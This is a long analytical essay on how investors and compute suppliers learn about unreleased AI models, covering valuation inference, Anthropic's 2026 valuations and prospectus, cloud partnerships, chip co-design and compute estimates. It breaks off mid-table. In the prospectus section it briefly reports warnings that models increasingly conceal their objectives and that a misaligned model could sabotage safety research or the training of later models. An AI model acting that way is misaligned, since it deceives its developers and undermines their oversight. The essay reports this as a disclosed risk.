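Most investors in a large funding round see only the price the lead investor agreed to. Suppose they know the lead started with the same 10% estimate as they did. If it then agrees to a price of $1,110 billion, they can infer that its estimate is now 30% and adopt that figure without seeing the model. This is a sensible use of someone else's knowledge, but it can fail in several ways.

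Followers may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second firm joins only because the lead did, and a third assumes the second saw its own, equally convincing demonstration. The third firm multiplies the odds by 3.9 again, arrives at 62%, and would pay up to $1,982 billion based on a single demonstration. In an informational cascade, people copy those before them and ignore their own information. A fund whose engineers found the developer's public model disappointing might still join because three famous firms had.

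The lead investor may also be the firm that the demonstration impressed most. Suppose ten firms see it and form estimates spread evenly between 10% and 30%. The average estimate, 20%, implies that the company is worth $840 billion, but the most enthusiastic firm, at 30%, sets the price at $1,110 billion. A follower should therefore ask how many firms saw the model and declined to lead, which the developer has little reason to volunteer.

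The terms of the deal can make the price almost meaningless as a guide to what the investor believes. Investors in private companies often get a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. If a lead investor learned nothing from the demonstration, it might still see only a 10% chance that the company's advantage over rivals is real, yet invest $30 billion at a $1,110 billion valuation. Its 2.7% stake is worth $81 billion if the advantage is real. If it isn't, and the company is sold for $300 billion, the preference returns the full $30 billion. On average the investor gets back about $35 billion, so it makes money even at a price nearly double its own estimate of the company's value. This is an extreme case, because preferences usually disappear when a company lists its shares. Still, anyone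 relying on the lead investor's price should find out whether they are getting the same terms.

A lead investor may have its own reasons to want a high price. If it already owns shares from an earlier round, the new valuation raises the reported value of its fund. If it sells chips or cloud services, some of the money it invests will come back as revenue.

### Anthropic's valuations in 2026

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled during 2026, and for part of that time its strongest model was available only to selected partners. If private knowledge of capability drives prices, there might be some evidence of that effect in this case.

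Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, when its annualized revenue was about $14 billion. By late May, annualized revenue was $47 billion, according to the investment site inter.capital. A funding round that month valued the company at $965 billion, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculated as 20.5 times annualized revenue. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company went public in November at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The November rows below use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

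| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Access to the strongest announced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Public |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | Restricted to partners |
| 18 November, listing price | $1,500 billion | $68 billion | 22 | Partly restricted |
| 19 November, first trade | about $2,000 billion | $68 billion | 30 | Partly restricted |

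Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation grew by a factor of 2.5 and its revenue by a factor of 3.4. If investors had paid the same multiple of revenue in May as in February, the company would have been worth $1,276 billion. On this simple accounting, revenue growth explains the whole increase in valuation, without any effect from news about Mythos. Mythos can't explain much of the revenue either, since most customers couldn't buy it until June.

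That doesn't prove that Mythos had no effect. Investors normally pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, because it has less room to grow. If they would have paid only 15 times revenue in May without the capability news, the company would have been worth $705 billion, and the news could account for the other $260 billion, or 44% of the rise. Nobody knows what multiple they would have paid, so the news could plausibly account for anywhere from none to perhaps half of the rise.

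The timing of the rise in valuation doesn't narrow the range much. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) still gave the valuation as about $380 billion in April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos. But inter.capital puts annualized revenue at $30 billion by then, so the old valuation was under 13 times revenue. A private company's official valuation changes only when it sells shares, and much of the jump in May probably reflected sales from the preceding months.

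From May to November the valuation rose by $535 billion. At May's multiple of revenue, revenue growth would account for about $427 billion of that and leave $108 billion, or 20%, unexplained. Some of this remainder is probably cash, because Anthropic raised $107.3 billion through the listing and a private sale of shares at the same price. The estimate also uses third-quarter revenue, which understates sales in November. Annualized revenue above $73 billion would eliminate the remainder.

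The first morning of trading is a reason not to read too much into any of these figures. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That added about $500 billion to the company's value overnight, nearly as much as it had gained since May, without any announcement about its models. By midday the price had slipped to about $107. In October the research firm New Constructs had estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, half its value in the bad case in the example above.

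Investors did receive some private information before the listing, but the known part is financial. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic gave investors a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. The actual results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. An investor who saw the projection had a good reason to pay more even without seeing an unreleased model. There is no public evidence that investors in the May round saw a model that the Mythos system card didn't describe.

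Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among seven strategic partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the listing price. All three had early access to Mythos Preview, so they may have known more than an ordinary buyer. But they paid the same $83 as everyone else who got shares at the listing price, and all of those buyers were up 34% the next morning. Their purchase is therefore weak evidence that secret knowledge made them confident, especially since Anthropic is also their customer.

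Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can measure how the price moves when Anthropic reveals something about its internal models, but only a large effect would be detectable. If the shares normally move by 4% in a day, news that changed the company's value by $60 billion would look like normal daily variation.

### What the S-1 told everyone

A registration statement should give retail investors the important facts that large funds might otherwise learn in private. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. The filing discussed automated AI research at length, mostly as a source of danger.

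The filing, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), states that Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer doesn't want, could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure alignment.

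The amendment went further by adding new wording to the risk factors, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Of everything reported from the filing, this comes closest to disclosing an unreleased capability. Anthropic lists it as a risk, but an investor who thinks automated research will decide which company wins could read it as the best news in the document.

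Such an investor would find support elsewhere in the filing. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A self-improving model could renew a lead that would otherwise fade within a year. The claim about research speed therefore bears on how long a lead lasts, which is the weakest part of the valuation argument.

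Some figures were already public. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported Anthropic's September announcement that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February, and collaborating on about 90%. "Leading" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. These shares are hard to convert into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest could add much more, or very little if people spend the time saved checking the results.

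The prospectus also disclosed a delay to a new frontier model that didn't exist yet. Anthropic had put off pretraining it for more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An investor could use this to push back her estimate of when the next big improvement would arrive. A passage on biology is harder to use, because the name "Claude" covers both public and internal models. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a claim that Anthropic had discovered a molecular machine "with Claude".

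None of the commentary cited here mentions the filing giving a score or a release date for an unreleased model. Anthropic already had a stronger model in-house by the time it filed, but it published that model's score only in December, after the listing. Its lawyers could argue that every frontier developer has a better model in-house, so buyers learn little from knowing that Anthropic's is a few months ahead of its products. Investors who think capability is most of the company's value would probably disagree.

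Critics have complained about other omissions. Kedrosky writes in one heading that the filing describes "Anthropic 1.0, Not 2.0". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second kind of prospectus that covers the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the second omission matters directly to shareholders, because a company that would hold back a profitable model for safety reasons is worth less to someone who cares only about profit.

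### Companies with nothing to sell yet

Some AI companies reach valuations in the billions, according to press reports, before they have any revenue, so investors must be paying for something other than sales.

| Company | Money raised | Valuation | What the public record shows about the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | The founders, and a plan to do research for years before selling anything |
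| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Nothing new |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | The team, with few details of the plan |
| Humans&, January 2026 | $480 million | $4.5 billion | The founders' records |

The valuation of Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's lab, rose more than sixfold in seven months without a product or a published result. Investors may have seen private research results, or they may have wanted a stake in one of the few still-small companies founded by a famous researcher. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

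Thinking Machines Lab's founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. One unnamed investor told The Information that in a pitch meeting she described a company with the best AI people but wouldn't answer questions about it. Other investors may have heard more. The company released its first product, a tool for customizing models, about three months after announcing its funding round.

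Investors can justify these prices without much belief in any secret capability. If success is worth $3 trillion and failure nothing, a $32 billion valuation requires only a 1.1% chance of success, or about 3.6% if later funding rounds dilute the investor's stake by 70%. The founders' reputations alone could convince her that the chance is that high, and a demonstration of a half-finished model might even put her off. Such small probabilities can't justify a $1 trillion valuation, so investors at that price have much more reason to ask for evidence.

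A serious weakness of reputation as an asset is that people can leave, whereas a working model would stay with the company. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab went to OpenAI in January 2026.

### Paying only when a milestone is reached

Investors who can't judge a capability claim today can make part of their investment depend on it proving true. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions, which it didn't name, were met. The Information had reported, from unnamed sources, that the second payment could depend on OpenAI either listing its shares by the end of the year or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI has since ruled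 out a 2026 listing. If the report was right and the terms haven't changed, only achieving AGI could trigger the second payment in 2026.

Google's 2026 commitment to Anthropic reportedly has a similar structure, with $10 billion in cash and $30 billion tied to milestones.

The price of the later shares matters as much as the condition. In the earlier example, suppose an investor agrees to buy $35 billion of shares at today's $570 billion valuation if the lead proves real. The company would then be worth $3 trillion and her shares $184 billion. Existing owners would have given up about $149 billion to her, roughly 6% of the rise in the company's value. If she must instead pay whatever the shares are worth at the time, the owners keep that value, and the agreement mainly guarantees that cash will be available.

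Anyone can check whether a company has listed on a stock exchange, but AGI has no agreed test, so a contract that depends on it needs someone to decide whether it has been reached. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A condition would be easier to apply if it named a set of sealed tasks, a success rate and a maximum cost per task, and had an outside evaluator run the test.

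A capability milestone can also require the kind of private demonstration it was meant to replace. A developer that reaches the target before releasing the model must prove it to the investor to collect the payment, and the investor then knows something the public doesn't. Both sides should agree in advance who will see the evidence and whether the payment must be announced, since rivals would learn nearly as much from a sudden $35 billion transfer as from a press release.

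### Is the secrecy marketing?

Sceptics argue that a developer gains from calling a model too dangerous to release. The claim attracts press coverage and suggests that the model is enormously powerful, and outsiders can't test whether it is. Sceptics usually cite GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released nine months later without obvious disaster. Anthropic's timing also invites suspicion, since it withheld Mythos and warned of self-improving AI while preparing to sell shares. Nolan wrote in an April article that withholding Mythos could benefit the company in the long run.

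One reply is that a company trying to sell shares has little reason to frighten investors. The website The State of AI makes this argument about Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had publicly given a high personal estimate of the risk of human extinction. It argues that no underwriter wants headlines like that in the weeks before a road show. The argument is persuasive about employees who speak out on their own, but less so about official announcements, because the company controls their wording and timing.

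Withholding a model also costs money, but perhaps not enough to rule out a commercial motive. Suppose a general release of Mythos would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% for the fifteen weeks the public waited. With revenue running at $40 billion a year, the company lost about $1.2 billion in sales, and less in profit because the model was expensive to run. If the publicity raised the company's valuation by 10% in a $30 billion funding round, the existing owners saved $3 billion.

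Anthropic's disclosures don't fit the marketing theory neatly. When it described Model 2 in August, it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", Axios reported. If talk of danger helped sell shares, the S-1 would have been the place to emphasize it, but Mowshowitz found that the filing made the company sound as normal as possible. Announcing a model that nobody can use also doesn't always impress people. When Google did this with Gemini 4 Carbon in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it a failure of marketing, even though the model topped a benchmark index.

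The motive is probably mixed, but an investor doesn't need to settle it, because a company's sincerity doesn't show whether its model is as good as it claims. To price the company, she mainly needs to judge how often a company without the capability would make the same announcement. Any company can easily say its model is "too dangerous to release", so the statement alone should barely change her estimate of what the model can do. Anthropic backed its claim about Mythos with a detailed system card, access for partners who could contradict it, and the public release of a model of the same class in June. By then anyone could check the claim, but the investors who bought in at $965 billion had already committed their money in May.

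## What cloud providers and chip makers learn, and what they give in return

Investors usually see only what a developer decides to show them. A compute supplier can also learn about an unreleased model by holding contractual rights to the developer's work, by having its engineers work with the developer's, and by watching how the developer uses the supplier's chips.

### What Microsoft may see at OpenAI

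The best-documented contractual rights are Microsoft's. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate roughly $100 billion in profit.

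OpenAI had also agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies replaced that condition with a right of first refusal for Microsoft. OpenAI then had to offer Microsoft each new order for capacity before going elsewhere, which would have let Microsoft see OpenAI's plans even for data centers Microsoft chose not to build.

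A new agreement in October 2025 ended the right of first refusal and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would also keep its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models. Those rights would last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI gave models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research, so Microsoft had rights even to models that OpenAI never planned to sell.

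If a model isn't intended solely for internal use, the research category excludes its architecture, code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Microsoft keeps its rights to those through 2032. If OpenAI intends a model for internal use only, Microsoft's rights to it could end two years earlier. If developers start keeping their best models internal permanently, as some employees have discussed, the most valuable models would fall into the category where Microsoft's rights expire first.

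OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that Microsoft's licence for models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

| What Microsoft may use | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 licence term |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
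| Models for internal use or research only | Through 2030, or until verified AGI | Not mentioned |
| Confidential training methods | Through 2030, or until verified AGI | Not mentioned |

Microsoft can still use the models behind OpenAI's products. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it doesn't change, so Microsoft can probably also see OpenAI's methods and internal-only models until the end of 2030. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. But that wording covers only payments, so reaching AGI might still end Microsoft's right to see the methods and internal-only models.

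A supplier with rights to a model may still not learn about it promptly. In 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had complained to OpenAI's leaders that they weren't explaining how o1 reasoned. A supplier that wants early knowledge should negotiate delivery dates and documentation as well as a licence.

### What engineers pass on

The best evidence on joint engineering comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The report describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent to hand over agreements and internal documents, using a power that lets it study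 an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September. FTC staff blacked out many details in the report, so readers often can't tell which company did what.

Section 5.3 of the study lists four kinds of technical information that the partners shared: the models themselves, methods for developing them, confidential chip designs, and suggestions for improving products such as networking and storage. Cloud providers also received business information, including revenue forecasts and usage figures, and one saw weekly revenue trends. The partners shared information through emails, regular meetings and staff exchanges. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge of technology. That is plausible, because an engineer who spends months helping to fix a partner's training runs will learn which ideas failed,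 which companies rarely include in presentations.

The documents contain some evidence of how the providers used what they received. At least one, an investor in its partner, had access to the outputs of the partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, a practice called distillation. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. A provider also based business decisions on figures showing how often customers chose its models over other companies' models. One wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs, which would help it decide where to build data centers and what chips to design.

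At least one contract barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The partner would have to install and test the model before launch, so it probably knew about each release at least a few days early.

In return, developers got discounts on computing, some of them significantly larger than certain publicly advertised discounts. Cloud engineers helped them fix problems, and at least one developer sought training data from its partner's products. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. In 2020, it was among the five most powerful supercomputers publicly known.

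According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, but two dissented from section 5, on the partnerships' possible effects. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a study that took less than a year and covered three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. He pointed out that staff had hedged throughout the section, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*.

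The objection is strong against the staff's suggestion that providers could use the information to build competing products, since the study doesn't establish that any provider succeeded. It is weaker against the evidence that the information was shared, which comes mostly from the company documents described in section 4. Ferguson himself wrote that the study "adds valuable insights" from those documents. However, they are more than two years old, and Anthropic, which was much smaller then, may since have negotiated stricter terms.

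### Designing chips together

A new chip takes years to design, so a developer that wants a chip suited to its future models has to describe those models long before they exist. The designer needs to know how much memory the models will use, how precise their arithmetic must be and how fast chips must exchange data, but not how good the models' answers will be.

Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future generations of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The FTC also cites an estimate by a participant in one partnership that such work had given the cloud provider more performance for its money. There is less evidence of joint chip design with Google. Multiple providers told the FTC, or wrote in their own documents, that their partnerships included co-design, but the FTC's study names Amazon as its example. Anthropic runs models on Google's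 chips (TPUs), and AllMind lists an April 2026 agreement between Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make them. The listing documents a purchase, and any joint design work has to be inferred.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of AI chips that OpenAI had designed. Brockman said on OpenAI's podcast that the company had used its own models to shrink parts of the design. Broadcom's engineers may therefore have seen an AI do a job they understand better than almost anyone, though he didn't say the models were unreleased. Microsoft might learn about these chips too. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI let it keep its rights to OpenAI's data-center hardware designs, and OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that the two companies were also collaborating on next-generation chips.

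A chip maker can infer something about a model from the hardware its developer requests. Suppose a developer asks for groups of 64 closely linked chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Each group would have 12.8 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) at one byte each, with some room to spare. The chip maker could guess that the developer is planning a model of roughly that size. But the developer might want the memory for a smaller model that reads very long documents, or want to keep its options open.

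### What a supplier can work out by watching

A supplier that knows nothing about a model can still estimate how much computing went into it. The number of operations is

chips × peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, uses 40% of that speed on average, and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then the total is

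100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26

McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each. A supplier that saw this run at Anthropic could therefore reasonably suspect a model that used more than three times the usual amount of computing. The supplier might know months before the public, but the estimate depends on assumptions the supplier can't easily check.

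| Change to the example | Operations spent on training the new model |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| The chips run at 25% of peak speed | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| The developer uses less precise arithmetic at twice the speed | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Half the time goes on experiments and failed runs | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| The chips only serve existing customers | 0 |

The last row is a real possibility. Techopedia reported that Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference" at Colossus, SpaceX's data-center complex in Memphis. Inference means running a finished model, so a supplier that assumed every large rental was for a training run would have been wrong in this case.

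Electricity use and network traffic can help distinguish training a model from serving it to customers. Pretraining usually keeps all the chips busy day and night, and the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another but little with the outside world. Customer use tends to rise and fall with the working day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it would for customers, although nobody outside receives them.

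Even a perfect count of operations isn't enough to determine the model's size. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. The 3.5 × 10^26 operations could therefore train a model with a trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, or one with half as many parameters on 115 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula includes only the active ones.

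The amount of computing a developer uses doesn't show the supplier how good the model is. Better training methods can get more from the same computing, and a failed run uses just as much electricity as a successful one. The supplier may learn more from what the developer does next. If the developer asks for a lot of extra capacity to serve customers within two weeks of the run ending, the model probably worked. If it starts another long run of the same size, the first model may have disappointed, though the developer could also be training a successor.

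Suppliers often get their earliest clue from a developer's orders rather than its metered usage. A developer that asks for three times its current capacity in two years expects to need it, and the supplier learns this long before any training run. But the order reflects only what the developer expects, which may be wrong.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic's largest suppliers include four companies that build competing models. Its S-1 calls the relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" and warns that these companies could put their own computing needs first. They may also "gain insight" into Anthropic's requirements that could shape their strategies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The table combines that article's figures with those in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic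 compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) and updates from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Money provided to Anthropic | Builds competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Investor | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Investor | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor, up to $5 billion | Yes |
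| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | None mentioned in these reports | Yes |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Lender, up to $42 billion | No |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so they know roughly how much computing Claude needs and how well it is selling. Nvidia has less of a conflict of interest. Although it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, it supplies the company through cloud providers, and Rijo lists no Nvidia frontier model as a rival to Claude.

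Owning shares in a developer gives a supplier a reason not to harm it. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost Microsoft $13.5 billion. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. But a supplier can learn from a developer without visibly harming it. If Google copied a training method that made Gemini slightly better, Anthropic might never notice, and Google's Anthropic shares might not lose value.

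Taking away votes or board seats does little to limit what suppliers learn. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of the company's Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Those partners can't choose directors, but they learn most of what they know as suppliers. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a company spokesperson said at the time that it would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

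SpaceX probably has the sharpest conflict of interest. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the original agreement, described in SpaceX's prospectus, charged Anthropic $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either side cancel on 90 days' notice. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX said in the filing it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers'. But that could change if xAI began a much larger training run. SpaceX would then have to choose between renting out chips and using them for its own research, and it could estimate how far behind Anthropic it was from Anthropic's use of the chips.

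Ninety days is not long to move to another supplier. The FTC found signs in OpenAI's public code that its move to Microsoft's cloud was still going on in December 2020, 17 months after the companies announced it. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency migration would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, about as much as three months' rent under its original agreement. A developer with so little time to move has a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier and may hesitate to complain about suspected misuse of information.

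### Separated teams, encryption and other safeguards

A cloud provider can promise that staff who work with a developer won't talk to colleagues who build competing models. This should work reasonably well for training methods, because few people need to know them. It works less well for plans and capacity, because someone senior has to decide whether the next 50,000 chips go to the provider's own researchers or to the developer. That person needs to know what both want and can't forget one side's plans when considering the other's.

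Some evidence suggests that the separation between providers' investment and cloud teams is weaker than companies suggest. One cloud provider said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment in a developer and the developer's cloud contract. But documents the FTC saw suggested that multiple companies regarded the two as linked, and one provider listed the chance of a large cloud contract as its first reason for a partnership. When FTC staff published the study, they had not yet determined how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

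A developer shouldn't rely on a supplier's promise of separation alone. Besides limiting who sees its plans, it could ask the supplier to keep those people off competing models for a year and to accept a yearly check by an outside auditor. The supplier would find these terms annoying, but a developer that spends $100 billion can probably get some of them. A supplier that owns shares in the developer may need to make further promises, which the section on securities law covers.

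If it works as intended, confidential computing hides the model's weights, training data and answers from the supplier. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to use it. In confidential computing, the hardware keeps the data in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and the developer can check remotely which software is running.

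Encryption doesn't hide the number of chips, how long they run or how much electricity they use, so the supplier can still do the calculation above. It also doesn't help much when a contract gives the supplier the right to use the model, as Microsoft's does. A developer that asks the supplier's engineers to fix a slow training run will probably have to show them some of the code.

Spreading work over several suppliers limits what each can see, but it also means that more companies know something. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building software that moves work between different companies' chips. If it divided a workload equally among four suppliers, each would see a quarter of it and might underestimate the total by a factor of four. Splitting work is easier with inference than with pretraining, which usually needs large numbers of chips close together.

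Suppliers with no AI models of their own may offer the best protection. Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the land, secure electricity and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. Partners that don't train models can't use what they learn to build a competitor to Claude, but they can still see how much electricity is used and could pass what they learn to a company that does train models.

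### Does a private demonstration win capacity?

No public case appears to show that a private demonstration won a developer scarce computing capacity. The closest is GPT-4, which Microsoft's executives saw a few months before Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. The FTC found that developers had to spend much of their partners' investments on those partners' cloud services, so OpenAI probably had to spend a good part of this money on Microsoft's computing capacity.

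But OpenAI had already released ChatGPT to the public about eight weeks before the investment. It ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, and millions of people were using it. Microsoft could have invested because of the demonstration, because of ChatGPT's popularity, or because it had been working with OpenAI for more than three years. The demonstration probably helped, but outsiders can't say how much.

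Another possible case is from spring 2026. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, and some suppliers had access before the public did. Broadcom's agreement to finance up to $42 billion of chip rent took effect on 31 March. The deal with Google and Broadcom came on 6 April, and on 20 April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later. This order of events is consistent with suppliers being impressed by Mythos.

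Revenue is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to company figures that AllMind collected. The company needed more chips to serve its customers and could more easily pay for them. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to meet unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. A $42 billion financing agreement also probably took longer to negotiate than the five weeks between 24 February and 31 March.

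The contracts support this explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's later payments depend on how much computing capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets, but Rijo describes no condition that depends on what an unreleased model can do. Broadcom accepts notes (a form of debt) in place of rent, and Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Cape Fear Advisors describes an investment vehicle that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, so the lenders depend mostly on Broadcom's finances and have even less reason to ask about models.

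The best argument on the other side is the size of the commitments. Forlini puts Anthropic's total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. The two totals presumably include different things, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name every supplier. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, in Akamai's filings, but no mention of Akamai in the prospectus.

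Even the lowest total equals eight years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year. The suppliers must therefore expect that revenue to grow a great deal, and the growth depends on models that don't exist yet.

The suppliers could have formed that expectation without seeing anything secret, since Anthropic's public models had improved quickly and sold well. They also don't have to trust Anthropic with the whole amount at once. Anthropic owes the three cloud providers the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean notes that it pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised another $107.3 billion in November. The original SpaceX agreement required even less trust, because SpaceX could count on only three months' rent, or about $3.75 billion.

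A supplier may prefer cash to a demonstration. In the earlier example of a $6 billion data center, the supplier is $2 billion short if the developer fails after two years. If the supplier puts the chance of such a failure at 20%, its expected loss is $400 million. A demonstration that convinced it the chance was only 10% would halve that to $200 million. A $1 billion deposit towards the final year's rent would do the same, because the supplier would then be only $1 billion short. The supplier also wouldn't have to judge whether a demonstration was honest.

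When computing is scarce, the supplier may not need either. One cloud provider wrote in a document obtained by the FTC that it would at least recover its building costs if its developer partner ran out of money, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. If that is true, the expected loss in the example is close to zero, and a demonstration can hardly reduce it. A supplier with several solvent customers for the same chips may still use a demonstration to choose between them, particularly if it wants shares in the winner. A demonstration is probably most useful to a young lab that has neither revenue nor cash for a deposit, although such a lab could first raise money from investors and use it to pay the supplier.

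## How knowledge of unreleased models leaks, and how fast

Whether a developer should show a model to an investor or supplier depends heavily on how likely the news is to leak. The earlier break-even examples used made-up leak probabilities because no AI company appears to have published a measured one. A few known cases, a simple formula and statistics from other industries give a rough estimate. When the source of a leak is publicly known, it is usually the developer's own staff or systems.

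### Seven routes

| Route | Example | Where the leak began | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press sources | Employees' accounts to Axios of their companies' strongest models, November 2026 | Developer | Unnamed sources |
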